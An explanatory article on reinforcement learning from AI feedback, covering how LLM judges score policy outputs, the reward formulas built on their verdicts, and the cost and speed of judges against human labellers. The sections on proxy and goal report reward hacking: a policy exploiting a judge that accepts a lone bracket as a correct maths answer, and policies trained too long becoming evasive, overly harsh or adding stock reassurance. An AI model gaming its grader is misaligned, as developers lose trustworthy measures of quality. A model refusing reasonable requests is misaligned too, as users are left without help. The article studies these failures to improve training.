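# LLM judgments as a reward signal in reinforcement learning from AI feedback: speed gains and exploitation of the judge

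## What does it mean to train a language model on another model's judgments?

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model, instead of a person, grades the outputs of the model being trained. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. This makes it fluent, but predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions, so developers train it further. Reinforcement learning, one of the main methods for this later stage, needs a score for every output that is higher for better outputs. In RLAIF, that score comes directly or indirectly from a model's judgment.

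### The training loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*. At each step, it receives a batch of prompts, which are questions or instructions, and writes several complete answers, or *rollouts*, to each. A scorer gives every rollout a number, the *reward*, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-scoring rollouts slightly more likely and low-scoring ones slightly less likely. The next step starts from the updated policy. This process doesn't require example answers for the policy to copy.

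Even small experiments need many scores. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. That one run produced 76,800 rollouts, and each needed a reward.

Developers could instead write good answers and train the model to imitate them. Murphy (2025), in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this is often not enough because people can rarely write enough demonstrations and usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning also lets a policy improve beyond the examples people can produce.

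### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), derives the reward from human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. People compared pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and needed to give feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment. The standard account for language models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The model first learns to imitate demonstrations, and three steps follow.

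1. **Preference labels.** A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. One ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.
2. **Reward model.** A second model learned to give any single output a score, such that the gap between two scores predicts the odds that a labeller would prefer one output to the other.
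3. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, which carried no human labels, and the reward model scored them. A KL penalty, a term that discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, was there to limit the damage from errors in the reward model.

So even in RLHF, a model rather than a person grades the rollouts during the third step, and it predicts people's preferences imperfectly. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted the preferences of the labellers whose judgments they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Part of the error comes from disagreement among the labellers, who agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons.

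### Where a model can take the labeller's place

A language model can replace the labellers in the first step of this pipeline, choosing the better output of each pair, with the later steps unchanged. It can also replace the reward model and score the rollouts itself during training. In either role it is an *LLM judge*, a large language model (LLM) that developers prompt or train to grade the policy's outputs.

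The first arrangement and the name RLAIF come from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who published *Constitutional AI* in December 2022. They wanted an assistant that would avoid harm without giving evasive refusals. People supplied 135,296 comparisons of which reply was more helpful, and a language model supplied 182,831 comparisons (57% of the total) of which reply was less harmful. For each harmlessness comparison, the researchers showed the model a conversation, two candidate replies and one of 16 written principles, picked at random. One principle asked for the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label recorded the probability the model gave to each option, so it also showed how close the judgment was. A single reward model then learned from both sets of comparisons, and the reinforcement learning ran as in RLHF.

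Humans contributed more than the phrase "AI feedback" suggests. People wrote the principles, the worked examples in the judge's prompt and 42,496 of the prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. The starting assistant had also learned to be helpful through ordinary RLHF. Before the reinforcement learning, that assistant criticised and rewrote its own harmful replies using the principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites. They removed the human labelling of harm and gave speed as one reason. When the objective changes, a developer can edit the principles and have the model label the pairs again, instead of collecting new human labels as in RLHF.

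Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, introduced the second arrangement as direct-RLAIF. An LLM judge rates each rollout from 1 to 10 during training, and there is no reward model. This addresses a problem they call staleness. A reward model learns from outputs of the initial policy, but the policy changes as it trains and eventually writes text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Developers can keep collecting new comparisons and training new reward models, but this takes time. An LLM judge that scores rollouts directly avoids staleness because it isn't trained on the initial policy's outputs, though it can still grade some outputs badly.

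The two arrangements therefore pass on different errors. A reward model trained on a judge's labels learns the judge's mistakes and adds its own when it copies the judge imperfectly. Direct scoring avoids the copying errors but trains the policy directly on the judge's scores.

### Which tasks need a judge

Some tasks can be scored without people or LLM judges. If a maths problem has a known answer, a short program can compare the policy's final answer with it and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs a set of tests. Murphy calls both verifiable rewards, meaning that a rule computes them.

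A question such as whether a three-day headache is a reason to see a doctor has no answer key. Two good replies may have almost no sentences in common, and a dangerous reply may differ from a good one only in a missing warning. Essays are hard to grade for the same reason. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how much a text's wording overlaps with a reference text, and Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that these metrics often miss fluency, logical coherence and creativity. Human readers can assess these qualities, but collecting their assessments takes time and money, so it is hard to do at scale. An LLM judge can apply written criteria to both medical replies and essays.

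Much of what people ask of language models is open-ended in this way. Ouyang and colleagues classified about 57% of the prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted to early InstructGPT models as open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% as classification or question answering. Those figures are from 2022 and cover only one company's users, and usage has surely changed since.

Developers also use judges in mathematics, because a simple rule can miss a correct answer written in a different form. They give the judge the reference answer and ask whether the policy's answer agrees with it. This setup also lets researchers train the policy on the judge's verdicts alone while a rule-based checker provides *gold labels*, a more trusted measure of quality used only for evaluation.

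### Proxy, goal and exploitation

The developers want outputs with a certain quality (the goal), but they train the policy to raise a score that stands in for it (the proxy). When the two differ on whether an output is acceptable, the judge has either accepted a bad output, which is a *false positive*, or rejected a good one, which is a *false negative*.

Rules make such errors too. Lyu and colleagues compared their rule-based checker with a blind hand audit of 200 responses and found five disagreements. In all five, the policy had given a correct answer but had not put it in the required box. These false negatives were fairly harmless, since a policy can learn to use the box. False positives can be worse because they let the policy earn reward without solving the problem. One of the judges in the same study, a small model built to verify maths answers, was 97.9% accurate on a static test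 but accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 63% of 471 maths problems.

A policy that learned to answer every question with that bracket would collect reward on most problems and solve none. This is *judge exploitation*, in which the policy raises the judge's score without raising the quality the judge was meant to measure. It is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stated objective by unintended means. "Exploitation" does not imply that the policy intends to deceive. The update reinforces whatever the scorer rewards, so a bracket that scores 1 is reinforced as much as a proof with the same score.

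The policy has to produce a flawed output before the update can reinforce it, so a flaw in the judge does not by itself amount to exploitation. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 families of trick answers and found them in only 19 of 174,760 responses from their untrained policy. To get exploitation within 300 steps, they first had to plant the tricks in the policy. They therefore measured exploitation as the rise during training in the share of outputs that the judge accepted but the gold checker marked wrong, which excludes the judge's errors at step zero.

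Milder cases of exploitation are harder to see because the output may be partly good. Bai and colleagues found that policies trained too long on their reward model became overly harsh towards harmful requests, or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to them. Such a sentence may be kind in a single reply, but when added by reflex it doesn't address the question. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and informally judged that the replies improved.

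Human feedback can fail in the same way. In Anthropic's earlier RLHF work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial. Human approval was the proxy, and the policy became less useful as it learned to get that approval.

### How the proxy and the goal come apart

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the basic measurement of this process before LLM judges were widely used. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they studied how true quality changes as a policy trains harder on a proxy. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and defined its scores as the gold standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters,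 on those labels. They then trained the policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the scores from both models.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning the gold score fitted the formula

R(d) = d (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, α reflects how much the policy gains from following the proxy and β how quickly the proxy goes wrong as the policy moves away. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance the formula returns to zero, and all the gains from training are gone.

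Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Although one policy had 1.2 billion parameters and the other 6 billion, their gold scores peaked after the policies had moved almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps doing so well past the point where readers would prefer a shorter answer. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers for this reason.

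In this experiment, as in the first arrangement above, one model labels pairs and another learns from the labels. Here, though, the labelling model is correct by definition because its verdict is the goal, so the only errors are those the second model makes in copying it. The experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want, which the researchers name as its main limitation. That gap is the whole problem in direct-RLAIF, so the exact formula may not carry over to LLM judges. There is still a more general reason to expect a similar divergence, which is that training favours whatever raises the score, including errors in the score.

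*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It strictly defines overoptimization as the regime in which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward. Judge exploitation is broader, since it also covers a policy whose true quality does not change. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports from experiments on school-level maths problems that LLM judges given only a prompt, with no worked examples, are easy to exploit with reinforcement learning.

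LLM judges are attractive because they give developers far more judgments per day than human labellers can, but that volume also gives the policy far more chances to learn to exploit the judge's errors. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one rollout in a thousand. Someone who checks 200 of its verdicts by hand has less than a one in five chance of seeing such an error. A training run of 76,800 rollouts would include about 77 of them, even if the policy did not learn to produce such rollouts more often. Each time, the update makes the wrongly accepted output a little more likely.

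## How is a judgment turned into a reward?

An LLM judge produces text, or probabilities for the next token, but the policy update requires one number per rollout. Several formulas convert the judge's output into that number, and each discards some information. How much the lost information matters depends on how the training algorithm uses the number.

### From rewards to advantages

Many experiments with LLM judges use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares their rewards. The *advantage* of rollout i, with reward r_i, is

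A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens (the word pieces a model writes one at a time) more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. In standard GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. The algorithm also limits each update. With the settings Lyu and colleagues use, it stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 28%, and stops lowering it once it has fallen by 20%.

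Suppose a judge gives each of eight rollouts a 1 (accept) or a 0 (reject), and a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (computed by dividing by seven instead of eight). If the judge accepts one rollout, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.354, so the accepted rollout has an advantage of about 2.47 and the other seven have −0.35 each. If it accepts six, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.463, so each accepted rollout has about 0.54 and each rejected one −1.62. In general, an accepted rollout's advantage is √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. A lone accepted rollout therefore has about 4.6 times the advantage of one of six, whether or not the judge was right.

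If the judge accepts all eight responses or none, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the update.

The formula also ignores the scale of the scores. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. If seven rollouts score 7.00 and the eighth scores 7.01, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if the judge had accepted it and rejected the rest. Fine-grained scores avoid ties, but GRPO can then magnify meaningless differences.

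### Scoring one output at a time

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a whole-number score. In the GRPO runs of *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and the reward was (score − 1)/4. With five possible scores and eight rollouts per group, at least three of the 28 pairs of rollouts must have tied scores.

**Expected score.** A language model gives a probability to every token it could write next, so a developer can read off the probability of each score instead of taking only the score the judge writes. Lee and colleagues normalised the probabilities of the scores 1 to 10 so that they summed to 1, and computed

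s = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10),

which they then rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Suppose that for one output the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 6. The expected score is 7.2. If the probabilities of 6 and 8 are the other way round, it is 6.8. A judge that reported only its most likely score would give both outputs a 7. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the same formula with scores from 0 to 9 because it separates outputs better. It does hide uncertainty, since a judge split evenly between 3 and 9 gives the same reward as one that is certain of a 6.

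**Yes or No.** A developer can also ask whether an answer is correct and compare the judge's logits for the two replies. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The reward is

r = σ(a·G + b), with G = logit(Yes) − logit(No) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With a = 1 and b = 0, the reward is the probability of Yes when Yes and No are the only options. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang instead calibrated the scores by fitting a and b for each judge on answers from the policies before reinforcement learning.

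Some developers turn such a probability back into a plain accept or reject, and where they set the threshold affects what the policy learns. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, one judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance then raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the answers, which meant a probability above 0.98. The correct answer "Rome", which the judge had given 0.96, then earned nothing, just as an answer given 0.10 would.

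**Averaged votes.** A judge that reasons in writing may reach different verdicts on the same output, because it samples its reasoning. A developer can call it k times and average the verdicts v, each 1 or 0:

r = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_k) / k.

Averaging k votes from the judge also works when its provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, but the result is noisy for small k. If the judge accepts an output 70% of the time, the average of five votes has a standard error of about 0.20. Two equally good rollouts will often get different rewards, and GRPO will train on the difference as if it were real. Taking the majority verdict instead loses more information, since three votes out of five then count the same as five.

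Voting reduces random variation but not errors that the voters share. Yue and Vance compared four judges from different developers on one set of questions. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases.

### Comparing rollouts with each other

Instead of scoring each output separately, a judge can choose the better of two. Liu and colleagues turned these choices into a reward by computing each rollout's win rate against the rest of its group:

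r_i = (number of other rollouts that the judge ranks below rollout i) / (G − 1),

where G is the size of the group. Scoring eight rollouts singly takes eight calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28, and the number grows roughly with the square of the group size. Liu and colleagues found that training took about six times as long as with single scores.

The order in which the judge reads the two outputs can also change its choice. Lee and colleagues found this position bias in their judges, especially the smaller ones, so they had the judge compare every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. For example, if the judge gives output A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the averaged preference is 55%. Comparing every pair in a group of eight in both orders takes 56 calls.

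Other ways of comparing responses need fewer calls to the judge. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) tests judges with a knockout tournament, in which eight responses meet in random pairs and the winners advance. This takes seven calls, but it identifies only the winner, and one wrong verdict can eliminate the best response in the first round. A judge can also rank the whole group in one call. The software described in *AgentTune* (2026) has a mode that does this and allows no ties, although its developers intend the judge mainly for evaluation, not for the training loop. Ranking eight outputs at once requires a much longer prompt, and the order of the outputs may still affect the ranking.

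Comparisons don't show how good the rollouts are in absolute terms. Every comparison has one winner, so the average win rate in a group is always one half, whether the eight rollouts are all excellent or all useless. This matters less in GRPO, which subtracts the group mean anyway. Comparisons also lose the size of the gaps between rollouts. If the judge ranks eight rollouts consistently, the best one always gets an advantage of about 1.43, however far ahead it is. If all eight are equally good, a judge that must pick a winner each time can still create differences for the update to reinforce. Rollouts can tie on win rate when the verdicts are inconsistent, for instance when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

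### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric replaces one overall judgment with several narrower ones. It lists criteria for a prompt, each with a weight, and the judge decides whether the output meets each criterion. Negative weights mark things the output should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula

R = (weights of the positive criteria met + absolute weights of the negative criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights).

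For the question about a three-day headache, a rubric might give a weight of 5 to naming the symptoms that need urgent care, 3 to stating how long to wait before seeing a doctor and 2 to suggesting simple remedies. A negative criterion of weight 2 could cover giving a definite diagnosis. A reply that leaves out only the waiting time earns 5 + 2 for the positive criteria it meets and 2 for avoiding a diagnosis, so its reward is 9/12 = 0.75.

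*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) normalises differently, subtracting the weights of negative criteria that apply and dividing by the sum of the positive weights alone. The same reply gets 7/10 = 0.7. If it also announced a diagnosis, the two formulas would give 7/12 (about 0.58) and 0.5. GRPO computes identical advantages with either formula because, for any one prompt, the first reward is the second multiplied by a constant plus another constant.

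The weights matter much more because they determine which failings can offset each other. In the headache example, a reply that omits the urgent symptoms scores 7/12, as does one that names them but omits both the waiting time and the remedies. A doctor might find the first reply far worse, but training does not favor the second because both receive the same score.

Yes-or-no verdicts on each criterion also produce ties. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, in which 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. They compared yes-or-no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 for each criterion. They trained two small policies with two judges and tested them on four sets of medical and science questions. Ratings reduced ties in all eight training settings and gave the higher average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with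 the larger judge. The ratings weren't consistently more accurate, so the benefit probably came from having fewer ties. Some of the gains were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

Checking four criteria separately for eight rollouts takes 32 calls. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), ordinary GRPO with rubrics averaged 7,716 judge requests per training step on medical prompts and 6,908 on science prompts. Putting all the criteria into one call per rollout reduces the 32 calls to eight, but Zhang and colleagues found that this increased ties in seven of eight settings and lowered the judge's accuracy in seven. The smaller judge also became more lenient, especially on criteria early or midway through the list.

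### What the judge reads and whether it reasons first

The same formula can give very different rewards depending on what is in the judge's prompt. A *reference-based* judge is given the correct answer, as in the mathematics tasks described earlier. A *reference-free* judge is given only the question and the policy's output, so it must either work out whether the output is correct or assess only whether it looks correct.

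Yue and Vance trained two policies using the same judge at its default threshold, with and without a reference answer. They tested the trained policies on new questions, giving 100 points for a correct answer, 50 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. On one question set, the policies averaged 72.6 and 85.9 points when the judge had the reference. They averaged 65.5 and 81.7 when it did not, barely above their untrained scores of 65.3 and 80.7. Making the judge stricter did not reliably make up for the missing reference. When the reference-free judge accepted only half of the untrained policy's answers, the second policy's average fell to 74.3.

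A reference answer helps only when someone can supply one, and the judge can still make errors with it. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a judge accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer even though its prompt included the reference.

Developers must also choose how much of the policy's output to show the judge. Lyu and colleagues extracted only the boxed final answer, or the last 1,000 characters if there was no box. Hiding the working keeps persuasive but wrong arguments away from the judge, although the fallback still let unboxed trick answers through. A judge without a reference answer usually needs the working, because otherwise it must solve the problem from scratch. In Wang's experiments the judge read the whole solution, and in one of them it rewarded a wrong answer. The policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead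 of 41. The judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, gave this solution a reward of 0.82.

Whether the judge should reason before it scores is less settled. Lee and colleagues asked the judge to explain which output was better, then added the explanation to the prompt and read the probabilities of the two choices. This consistently brought its choices closer to human preferences. Longer reasoning takes more computing, and the score then depends on which explanation the judge happened to write.

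Zhang and colleagues tested whether a judge should write a short critique of each rubric criterion before or after its verdict. Asking for the verdict first gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, and the advantage was clearest with the smaller judge. They suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it. That would explain why verdict-first judges did better than critique-first judges, but not why they also did better than judges that wrote no critique. A critique written after the verdict cannot change it, so that second difference must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

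The judge can stay frozen or change during training. A frozen judge applies the same standard throughout, so rewards from different steps are comparable, but its errors also persist, and the policy can learn to exploit them. Developers can instead retrain the judge or revise its rubric when new failures appear. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work arguing for this, because a rubric written in advance can miss behaviour that emerges only during training. But a rising reward may then reflect a more lenient judge instead of a better policy, so developers need a separate, fixed measure of progress.

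### Credit for individual tokens

All of these methods give one reward to a whole output. If a long medical reply contains one dangerous sentence and still scores above its group's average, GRPO reinforces that sentence along with the rest. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to divide the reward among the tokens using the judge's internal computations.

Inside a language model, each token is represented by a list of numbers called its embedding. The method computes how the log-probability of the judge's verdict would respond to small changes in each token's embedding (the gradient g_t), and multiplies this by the embedding e_t itself:

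b_t = g_t · e_t.

The product estimates how much token t contributed to the verdict. A softmax turns these estimates into positive shares α_t that sum to 1, and token t receives the reward α_t × r, where r is the reward for the whole output. GRPO then computes a separate advantage for each token from its own reward plus the rewards of all later tokens.

The judge was a frozen copy of the untrained policy. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 44.5 on HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics, after training with the new method and 39.5 after ordinary GRPO. A second test grader, from another model family, gave them 36.4 and 32.4. The new method needed 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer training steps to match ordinary GRPO on two medical datasets. Both graders were language models, so these results don't show whether doctors would prefer the replies.

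The method needs access to the judge's weights, so it can't use judges available only through a provider's interface. The shares are never negative, so when an output meets a positive criterion, even text that counted against the verdict gets a small reward. In that case, early tokens also get credit for everything after them. Most importantly, the shares measure what influenced the judge, which may differ from what made the output good. If the judge wrongly accepts an output, the method could give the most credit to the words that misled it.

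## How much faster and cheaper is a judge than human labelling?

Compared with human labelling, an LLM judge can lower the price of each label, shorten the wait for a batch of labels, and reduce the work needed when the definition of a good output changes. These savings differ in size, and a developer can lose some of them during training, because a judge that scores every rollout adds time to every step and needs its own computing power.

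### The price of a label

Lee and colleagues estimated that a preference label cost about $0.06 from a language model and $0.67 from a person. The task was to choose the better of two summaries of a post on the forum Reddit. They based the model's price on the number of tokens it reads and writes. The prompt averaged 830 tokens and the judge's explanation 61. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written. Since the judge compared each pair twice, once in each order, a label cost

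2 × (830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000) ≈ $0.057.

The human price comes from Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words each. At the midpoint, reading a post and two summaries totalling 304 words cost $0.67, nearly 12 times as much as the model's label.

Both prices date from 2023, so the ratio is illustrative rather than current. The estimate also uses GPT-4's prices, although the labels in the experiments came from Google's PaLM 2. It leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the judge. It may also understate the cost of judging, because a second call is needed to get the judge's choice after its explanation. If a provider charged for that call in full, an AI label would cost about $0.11, and a human label would cost only six times as much.

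The length of the judge's reasoning can change the cost per label much more. At the same prices, a judge that wrote 2,000 tokens per comparison instead of 61 would cost $0.29 per label, and one that wrote 5,000 would cost $0.65, about the same as a human labeller.

More calls to the judge don't always produce a better label. Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's verdicts over 16 sampled explanations instead of using one. This took 16 times as many calls, but agreement with human preferences fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed in the sampling.

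The human price in this estimate is for ordinary annotators, and experts cost more. If a doctor who earns $100 an hour takes five minutes to compare two replies about a headache, that label costs about $8.30. Even a judge that reasons at length would be far cheaper, but it saves money only if its labels are good enough to replace the doctor's.

Lee and colleagues used a dataset of about 92,000 human preference comparisons between summaries. At their prices, labelling it would cost about $62,000 with people and $5,500 with a model. The saving would matter to a small research group, though a large developer may care more about the time saved.

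### The time to collect the labels

In the 300-step training run by Lyu and colleagues described earlier, the judge scored all 76,800 rollouts. Such a run took 4.8 hours on average on one GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip developers usually use to train and run language models). That is 16,000 judgments an hour, even though the time also includes generating the rollouts and updating the policy.

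If a person needed one minute for each judgment, the same work would take 1,280 hours, or 32 weeks of full-time work. A team of 40, about the size of OpenAI's team for InstructGPT, would need 32 hours each. They couldn't work those hours in one stretch, because the policy generates each batch only after training on the previous one. The whole team would have to be available 300 separate times, for at least 6.4 minutes each. With the judge, an entire step took less than a minute.

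One minute per answer is an assumption. These were maths problems with known answers, and someone who only compares the final answer with the correct one might need ten seconds, which would make the total 213 hours. A long medical reply would probably take more than a minute.

The comparison also overstates the judge's advantage over RLHF, because in RLHF a reward model scores the rollouts and people label far fewer outputs. In the summarization experiments by Lee and colleagues, the policy went through about 117,000 posts eight times, so it wrote more than 900,000 summaries. The human dataset used to train the RLHF reward model had only a tenth as many comparisons. The reward model is also fast, because it reads each output once and returns a number without writing any text.

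A judge's advantage over RLHF is therefore in producing the labels, not in scoring the rollouts. People would need about 1,530 hours to label 92,000 comparisons at one minute each. That is roughly a working week for a team of 40, plus time to recruit and instruct them.

A model could do this in less than an hour. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a judge with 32 billion parameters, running on a separate server with eight GPUs, answered 5,888 questions about medical replies in about 60 seconds, with a short explanation for each. At that rate, comparing 92,000 pairs in both orders would take about half an hour. This is a rough estimate, since longer texts or explanations would slow the judge down, but it could be many times slower and still finish in well under a week.

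### Refreshing and redefining the labels

The time saved grows if a developer needs labels more than once, for example to replace a stale reward model. Suppose a developer pauses training five times to collect 20,000 new comparisons each time. A team of 40 people would need a little over eight hours per round, so training would pause for about five working days in total. At the 2023 prices, each round would cost about $13,400 with people and $1,200 with a model. The model might finish a round in minutes, but the developer would still have to train the new reward model.

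Changing the criterion is harder with human labels because a preference label records which output someone chose but not why. If a developer decides that medical replies should always name the symptoms that need urgent care, the old labels can't show which reply is better under the new rule, so people have to compare the pairs again with new instructions. With a judge, the developer only has to edit the prompt, as with the principles in *Constitutional AI*, and with direct scoring there are no stored labels to replace.

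The policy still has to learn from the new criterion, which takes the same number of steps whoever defined it. The medical runs of Zhou and colleagues went through 4,500 prompts five times, with 64 prompts per step. That makes about 350 steps of 115 seconds each, or 11 hours. A developer with a similar setup could edit the judge's prompt in the evening and have a new policy the next morning, whereas with human labels they might first need a week of relabelling.

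When a judge uses rubrics, changing its instructions can involve much more than editing one prompt. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a separate rubric for every training prompt before training began, then reused the rubrics for all the rollouts. GPT-5, which they used through OpenAI's API, wrote rubrics for 1,865 prompts in about 10 minutes. An open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) with 397 billion parameters took about six hours on 16 of their own GPUs.

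At those rates, generating rubrics for the roughly 13,000 training prompts would take a little over an hour with GPT-5 and about 42 hours with the open-weight model. Weng and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, since they can't see how much hardware OpenAI used. They tested the open-weight model's rubrics only for ranking existing outputs. Running the model was too expensive and slow for them to repeat the reinforcement learning with its rubrics.

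A developer also has to check whether an edit has improved the judge. Lee and colleagues compared prompts by checking the judge's choices against human preferences on samples of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. At $0.06 per label, testing one prompt this way costs around $200. The test relies on existing human labels. If the criterion changes, those labels measure the wrong thing, and people have to label at least a new test sample.

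Agreement with human labels may not show how useful a judge's labels are for training. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues labelled the same summaries with a short prompt and with a detailed prompt that also asked for an explanation. The short prompt's labels matched human preferences 76.1% of the time, and the detailed prompt's 78.0%. But the reward model trained on the short prompt's labels scored higher, at 77.9% against 74.2%. After reinforcement learning, human raters preferred the policy from the detailed prompt in 59% of comparisons.

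Writing the better prompt took minutes, but showing that it was better required two training runs and a panel of human raters. An LLM judge can do some of this checking, and Lee and colleagues used one to help choose among saved versions of each policy. They still paid people for the final evaluation, in which three raters assessed each of about 2,000 sets of outputs.

### The judge's share of a training step

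When a judge scores the rollouts directly, its speed affects every step of the run. A reward model only reads each rollout, but a judge that explains its verdict also writes text, one token at a time, and a rubric may require a dozen such verdicts per rollout. A run with a reasoning judge can be slower than RLHF with a reward model. For direct scoring, Lee and colleagues switched from the largest version of PaLM 2 to the smallest to save computing power.

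Zhou and colleagues report how long each part of a step took. Their policy had 7 billion parameters and ran on one server with eight GPUs, while the judge ran on another. At each step the policy wrote eight rollouts for each of 64 prompts. The rubrics had 11.5 criteria on average, and the judge checked each criterion in a separate call, which gives

64 × 8 × 11.5 = 5,888 calls.

Each step took about 115 seconds, of which generating the rollouts took 40, judging them 60 and updating the policy 15. Over the whole run, the judge answered about 2 million questions. People taking one minute per question would have needed more than 34,000 hours.

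If the judge were instant, a step would take 55 seconds instead of 115, so a faster judge could make training at most 115/55 ≈ 2.1 times as fast. In general, if judging takes up a share s of each step, a faster judge can speed up training by at most a factor of 1/(1 − s).

Zhou and colleagues reduced judging time by replacing their judge with a model that has about the same total number of parameters but uses only about a tenth of them for each token. Judging then took 18 seconds and a full step took 73 seconds, which would shorten the run from about 11 hours to seven.

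With the faster judge, the policy's score on 500 HealthBench questions fell from 56.4 to 48.9. The untrained policy scored 23.4, so using the faster judge saved about four hours but lost nearly a quarter of the improvement from training. Zhou and colleagues call this a slight degradation, which seems generous. A standard comparison with human experts would not have predicted the drop. On 940 criteria, the original judge's Cohen's kappa with the experts (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.76, and the faster judge's was 0.74.

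Weng and colleagues measured the delay against a run with no judge. Their main runs scored 512 rollouts per step and combined a rubric score, an overall score from 0 to 10 and automatic checks, for example on length. The checks take little time, but a judge produces the other two scores. To save time, they let the judge reason before its verdict only on criteria with higher weights. The table shows the average seconds per step over the first 100 steps.

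| Reward | Writing and judging | Rest of the step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 154 | 159 | 313 |
| Judge, after all rollouts are complete | 156 + 247 | 160 | 563 |
| Judge, while the policy is still writing | 291 | 158 | 449 |
| Faster judge, while the policy is still writing | 179 | 158 | 337 |

A training step took 80% longer with an LLM judge that ran after the policy than with rule-based rewards. Using a faster judge and running it at the same time as the policy cut the increase to 8%.

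These percentages leave out the extra hardware. Weng and colleagues trained the policy on 16 GPUs and ran the judge on another 16, which several experiments shared. If a single run had used all 32, even the fastest setup with a judge would have used more than twice as much GPU time per step as the rules did. With an instant rule, Zhou and colleagues would have needed eight GPUs for 55 seconds per step. With the judge, they used 16 GPUs for 115 seconds, about four times as much GPU time, and each server was idle for roughly half of each step.

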